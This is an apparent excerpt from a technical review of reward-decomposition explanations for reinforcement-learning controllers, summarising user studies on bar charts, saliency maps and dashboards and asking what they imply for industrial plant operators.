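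The method without a reward model adjusts the controller directly so that its behavior resembles the preferred stretches. This leaves no reward to split into objectives, so an engineer could only explain the controller's moves by what they lead to. Its violations were small but frequent, occurring in about 12% of the 15,000 simulated steps.

A team that plans to explain the optimizer's moves could ask the expert about one objective at a time and train a separate network for each. This would take more comparisons, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the objectives.

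### Three remedies

Engineers who want bars with a clear meaning can **retrain the controller on a sum**, but the bars will then describe a new controller. Averaging the driving scores would rate scores of 0.1 and 1 above two scores of 0.5, while the product rates them far below. A sum can still discourage bad scores if the penalty on each component grows faster than its shortfall. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall from 1, the uneven pair gets a total penalty of 0.81 and the even pair 0.50, which restores the product's ranking in this case. The engineers would have to test whether the new controller performs as well, because small changes to a reward can matter a great deal. Tracey and colleagues found this when they used the narrower error range on a harder plasma shape. Training from scratch with the narrower range raised the average error in one key position from 0.67 to 1.20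 cm, while switching to it after ordinary training lowered the error to 0.29 cm.

**Using a stated rule to divide each step's reward among the objectives** leaves the controller unchanged. This suits developers, who can learn what the rule does and watch for sudden changes. Operators would need to know the rule to read the bars, which would be hard during a disturbance. A simple safeguard is to calculate the bars under two or three rules and show only those that keep the same sign. In the driving example, this would hide both bars, which is reasonable because the method can't show whether the car acted for safety or comfort.

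For most operators, **predicted outcomes in physical units** are the better choice. Here is an invented forecast for an antenna under the reward of Terra and colleagues:

| Predicted outcome | Tilt down | Leave alone | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signal strength | −111 dBm | −108 dBm | −110 dBm |
| Signal quality | 14 dB | 12 dB | 13 dB |
| Reward per step | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

The reward bars would show only that leaving the antenna alone gains 0.6 on coverage and loses 0.4 on quality. The forecast also shows that three of the four figures lie within 1 dB of a threshold, so a small error could reverse the choice. The forecast doesn't depend on the reward's formula, so it also works for a product, a minimum or a learned reward.

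An operator can't tell from the outcomes alone which difference decided the move. A program can test this by giving both moves the same value for one outcome and recalculating the reward. If both driving moves had the same time to collision, the margin of 0.20 would disappear. Equalizing comfort would change nothing, because both moves already have the same comfort value. The results needn't add up to the margin, so a display should present them as separate what-if questions rather than as bars.

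The recalculation also has to use individual rollouts instead of average outcomes. Suppose the reward is safety multiplied by comfort, and a move is equally likely to lead to perfect safety with no comfort or perfect comfort with no safety. Both scores average 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25, but the controller would earn zero every time.

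## User studies: what people understood from the bars

Even an exact split helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested this with students, online workers and software engineers. Some researchers asked participants to predict a controller's next move, and others asked which objective the controller prioritized most. Several also asked participants how confident they felt, but confidence was a poor guide to understanding.

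### Predicting moves in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. They watched a controller play a simple strategy game. Each turn, the controller had to attack one of four quadrants of a map, which might contain things such as an enemy fort or a friendly town. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends, and its reward had six components.

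All participants saw the moves and the score. One group also saw bars with the component values of every possible move. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game map that affect a value most. A third group got both, and a control group got neither. Each person went through 14 decisions and predicted each move before seeing its explanation, so the bars could help only with later predictions.

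At the end, participants described how the controller made its decisions, which the researchers scored. People who had seen bars scored significantly higher than people who had not (F = 6.45, p = 0.012). The effect was modest, since this F value implies that the bars account for about 5% of the variation in scores. The saliency maps account for about 2%, which could be chance (p = 0.086). Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group, and that difference accounts for about 12% of the variation in those two groups' scores.

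Participants learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. Of the 46 who wrote that the controller tries to maximize its score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaves differently when it is about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved with practice. In four of the decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. In three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. Some people in that group tried to use everything they had seen, while one member of the control group predicted correctly by simply assuming that the controller would attack the weakest enemy.

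People had the most trouble with decisions that went against their intuition. Twice the controller attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and every group did worse than random guessing. In one of these cases, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong. That decision depended mainly on the controller's own health, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see how much it mattered. A component value shows what a move is expected to gain, but not which measurement the forecast depends on. On a distillation column, a quality bar would likewise not show whether the controller was responding to a temperature or to a change in the feed.

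The explanations also took time to read. On every decision, seeing both bars and saliency maps added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time on 17 decisions, although they had 8 minutes for most of them, compared with 10 decisions for the other three groups combined.

### A fault that only people with bars noticed

Anderson and colleagues trained the controller with decomposed SARSA, so its value estimates account for the random moves it made in training. After training, it apparently never attacked a friend when it had another choice. Yet the bars often showed large expected losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars.

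A rough calculation shows how large such an error can be. By the end of training, the controller moved at random in 10% of turns. If one quadrant always holds a friend, random moves hit that friend in 2.5% of turns. Anderson and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so all future turns together count as much as nine present ones. Every move therefore has an expected loss of about 0.23 times the penalty for hitting a friend, although the trained controller will not hit any.

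This loss cancels in an RDX if the game continues for equally long after both moves, but not if one move is more likely to get the controller destroyed, because an early end avoids the imagined losses. The participant who gave the best description wrote that the controller had come to count its own destruction as a gain because it weighted possible damage to its allies so heavily. A plant's controller with the same fault could overrate moves that lead to a shutdown.

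The case against decomposed SARSA was mostly theoretical until Anderson and colleagues' game, in which some people with no training in AI noticed the error. But most of those who saw the bars did not mention it, so plant managers can't count on operators to catch false forecasts.

### Identifying a controller's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked online workers what a controller valued most. After screening, 127 people judged four cars on a simulated highway, and 159 judged three controllers that played Pacman. The cars earned different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane. For each pair of objectives, participants chose the one the controller preferred or said it was indifferent. A random answer would be right a third of the time.

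Half the groups saw bars next to still images of selected scenes, and the others saw short videos of scenes without bars. Septon and colleagues picked the scenes either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments when the choice of move greatly affects the composite value.

Bars helped in both tasks. On the highway, both groups with bars identified significantly more priorities than either group without them (p between 0.014 and 0.018). The evidence was stronger for Pacman (p < 0.001). Two of the comparisons were difficult. In one, a car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. In the other, a Pacman controller valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills.

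| What participants saw | Correct: speed over lane changes | Correct: ghosts over pills |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random scenes, video | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes, video | 26% | 30% |
| Random scenes with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with bars | 55% | 31% |

The bars roughly doubled participants' success rate for the car. For Pacman, even the best group did slightly worse than random guessing, and the choice of scenes seems to have mattered more than the bars. Across all the controllers, HIGHLIGHTS did not significantly help people who already had bars.

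The highway results are more convincing because the designers' rewards determine the right answers. In Pacman, the rewards alone did not determine a controller's priorities, because a maze contains far more pills than ghosts. Septon and colleagues therefore watched each controller play several games and examined its moves and Q-values to identify its priorities. The answer key thus came partly from the same kind of values that the bars showed, which favours participants who could see the bars. The Pacman bars also covered only the chosen move, so participants could not compare it with an alternative, which an RDX would have allowed.

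### What HRA's values could teach them

The controllers in both tasks used HRA, which updates each component as if the controller maximized only that component from the next step on. Scaling a component's reward doesn't change the best policy for that component, so its value grows in exact proportion to the reward. In a test of priorities, the bars can therefore reveal the designers' rewards but predict poorly what the car will do.

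Here is an invented example with the rewards of the car in the table above, ignoring discounting, crashes and the right-hand lane:

| Objective | Points each time | If the car serves only this objective | If the car serves both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speeding up | 8 | 6 times, 48 points | 3 times, 24 points |
| Changing lanes | 5 | 7 times, 35 points | 6 times, 30 points |

HRA's bars would be 48 and 35, and a participant would conclude that the car prefers speed, which is the correct answer in the test. Bars that forecast the car's actual behaviour would be 24 and 30. The same participant might well choose lane changes and be marked wrong, so better forecasts could have lowered scores.

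Septon and colleagues' result still matters because participants learned what drives the controller's choices, just as the phantom gold showed what drove them in Cliffworld. But the bars could not show how much the controller did to avoid a crash, which lost the car 3 points and ended the run, because the network had no separate output for crashes.

### A dashboard for software engineers

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) uses a controller whose trade-offs are closer to a plant's. The controller runs a simulated website and can add or remove servers and change how often pages include optional content that takes extra computing. Its reward is a weighted sum of user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. Metzger and colleagues used the update rule of Juozapaitis and colleagues, so the component values are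 meant to describe the policy the controller actually follows.

Their dashboard, XRL-DINE, shows the component values in two forms. One is the raw value. For the other, a program subtracts the value of the worst available move from each component, so that no bar is negative. On the invented column, the second form would look like this:

| Reward component | Raise steam | Hold steam |
|---|---:|---:|
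| Energy | 0 | 6 |
| Quality | 9 | 0 |
| Throughput | 0 | 2 |
| Penalty | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **8** |

The totals equal the original composite values only by coincidence. Subtracting one column from the other still gives the RDX, but the height of each bar now depends on the worst move in the list. If the list also included closing the steam valve, with a quality value of −100, the quality bars would grow to 95 and 86. Quality would then seem to dominate the other objectives, although the choice between raising and holding steam had not changed.

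The tallest bar can mislead on the website too. In one case, the controller decided to change nothing, and user satisfaction had by far the tallest bar. Metzger and colleagues point out that user satisfaction alone would not have ruled out adding a server, and that running costs, which had a much smaller bar, were the deciding factor.

The dashboard also labels some moves "uncertain" and names the move that would have been better for another objective. The label is misleading because the program applies it when a different move is clearly better for one objective. That is a conflict between objectives, and the controller's overall choice may still be clear. An operator who saw "uncertain" on a plant's display might take over unnecessarily.

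In the study, 54 engineers used the dashboard to answer eight single-choice questions about why the website was in a certain state, why the controller had made a move, and which goal it was pursuing. They got 76% right, compared with the 21% expected from random answers, a large effect (r = 0.82). But the study had no control group. Metzger and colleagues considered such a comparison unfair, because people without the dashboard could only guess. That reason is doubtful for some of the questions, since the dashboard also plots the website's state and the controller's moves, and an engineer could have learned a good deal from those plots alone. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024), in a journal article of the same title, later divided 73 engineers into groups with and without the dashboard, which is a much better way to measure its effect.

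The questions about why the controller chose one move over another were the hardest. On two of them, only 61% and 63% of the engineers were right, and they took about two minutes and a minute and a half on average. Operators would ask exactly this kind of question. Over all eight questions, the engineers gave 0.67 correct answers a minute, or one every 90 seconds. (Metzger and colleagues write that each took about two-thirds of a minute, which confuses the rate with the time.)

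Only 22 of the 54 participants answered all the control questions about the introduction correctly, and those 22 solved 82% of the tasks. Several participants criticized the dashboard's visual design, and nearly a third found it hard to learn. Metzger and colleagues also warn that the bars may be harder to interpret when moves take effect at different speeds. For example, a new server needs time to start while removing optional content helps at once, and a plant has many such differences.

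### Feeling informed

The engineers' ratings of whether the dashboard would be useful were 64% positive and 15% negative. Their ratings for ease of use were 53% positive and 28% negative. Such ratings matter if a plant wants people to use a display, but they don't show whether people understand it. Septon and colleagues found that bars improved participants' answers in the highway task, but participants' confidence and satisfaction stayed about the same.

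Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared ratings with accuracy more directly. They trained Ms. Pac-Man controllers with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. For each question, 100 online participants saw an explanation and chose one of the four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

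| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video of a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected reward in each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next move in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next move almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with the description was close to guessing. When they were very confident in an answer based on it, they were right only 21% of the time. Operators asked to choose the clearest display for their plant could easily choose one they misread.

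None of these explanations splits the reward by component. The 40-step one splits it by time, and its small advantage over guessing came almost entirely from one goal. Participants recognized the controller that was trying to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, because only its rewards were negative. For the other three goals, the average was about 30%. The result suggests that timing alone reveals little about a controller's aims, but it doesn't show how well component bars work. A bar labelled "dots" would have revealed the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their study, where the bars may have matched the question too closely.

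### From these participants to plant operators

None of these studies specifically recruited plant operators. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), most explanation methods for reinforcement learning serve developers, whereas other users need higher-level explanations they can act on. Operators don't fit either group well, because they may know nothing about Q-values but know the process far better than a student knows a new game.

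Operators' expertise could help or hurt. An experienced operator might see at once that a quality forecast is impossible with the present feed. But Anderson and colleagues' participants did worst when a move went against their intuition, and operators have much stronger intuitions about their own plant. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) found that explanations did not significantly improve performance when people worked with an AI agent in real time. Preliminary patterns in that study suggested that the benefit might depend on expertise, which is a good reason not to assume that results from students carry over to operators.

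**Time pressure** is another difference. The strategy game paused for up to 8 minutes while a participant thought, but a column keeps running. The engineers took 77 seconds on average to answer a question from the dashboard. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues recommended 12 settings every five minutes. At the engineers' pace, an operator would need about 15 minutes to answer one question about each setting, and the controller would recommend three more sets in that time.

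Nobody would ask about every setting, so a display for many simultaneous loops has to select the moves worth explaining. HIGHLIGHTS and the conflict markers in XRL-DINE both do this. Metzger and colleagues could mark anywhere from almost no time steps to all of them by changing one threshold, but their participants used a fixed threshold. A threshold that suits an engineer reviewing a few minutes of operation may mark too many moves for someone who is also answering alarms.

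The largest difference between these studies and plant operation is that an operator must decide whether to take over. Participants predicted moves or named goals, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus. An operator normally knows what the move is and has to judge whether it is sound. Simple accuracy is a poor measure of this skill, because most moves that surprise an operator may be fine.

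Suppose 2% of surprising moves are mistakes. An operator who never intervenes is right 98% of the time. Another operator uses the bars to recognize 80% of the mistakes but also stops 10% of the sound moves. Over 1,000 surprising moves, this second operator prevents 16 of the 20 mistakes and stops 98 sound moves. The second operator is right only about 90% of the time, but still has the better policy if a mistake does more than about six times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention.

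A study with operators could measure both rates on a training simulator. It would have to mix sound but surprising moves with real mistakes, including some where the bars look plausible because a faulty sensor gave the critic wrong readings. It should also compare the bars with a plain forecast of temperatures, purity and steam use, which operators already know how to read.
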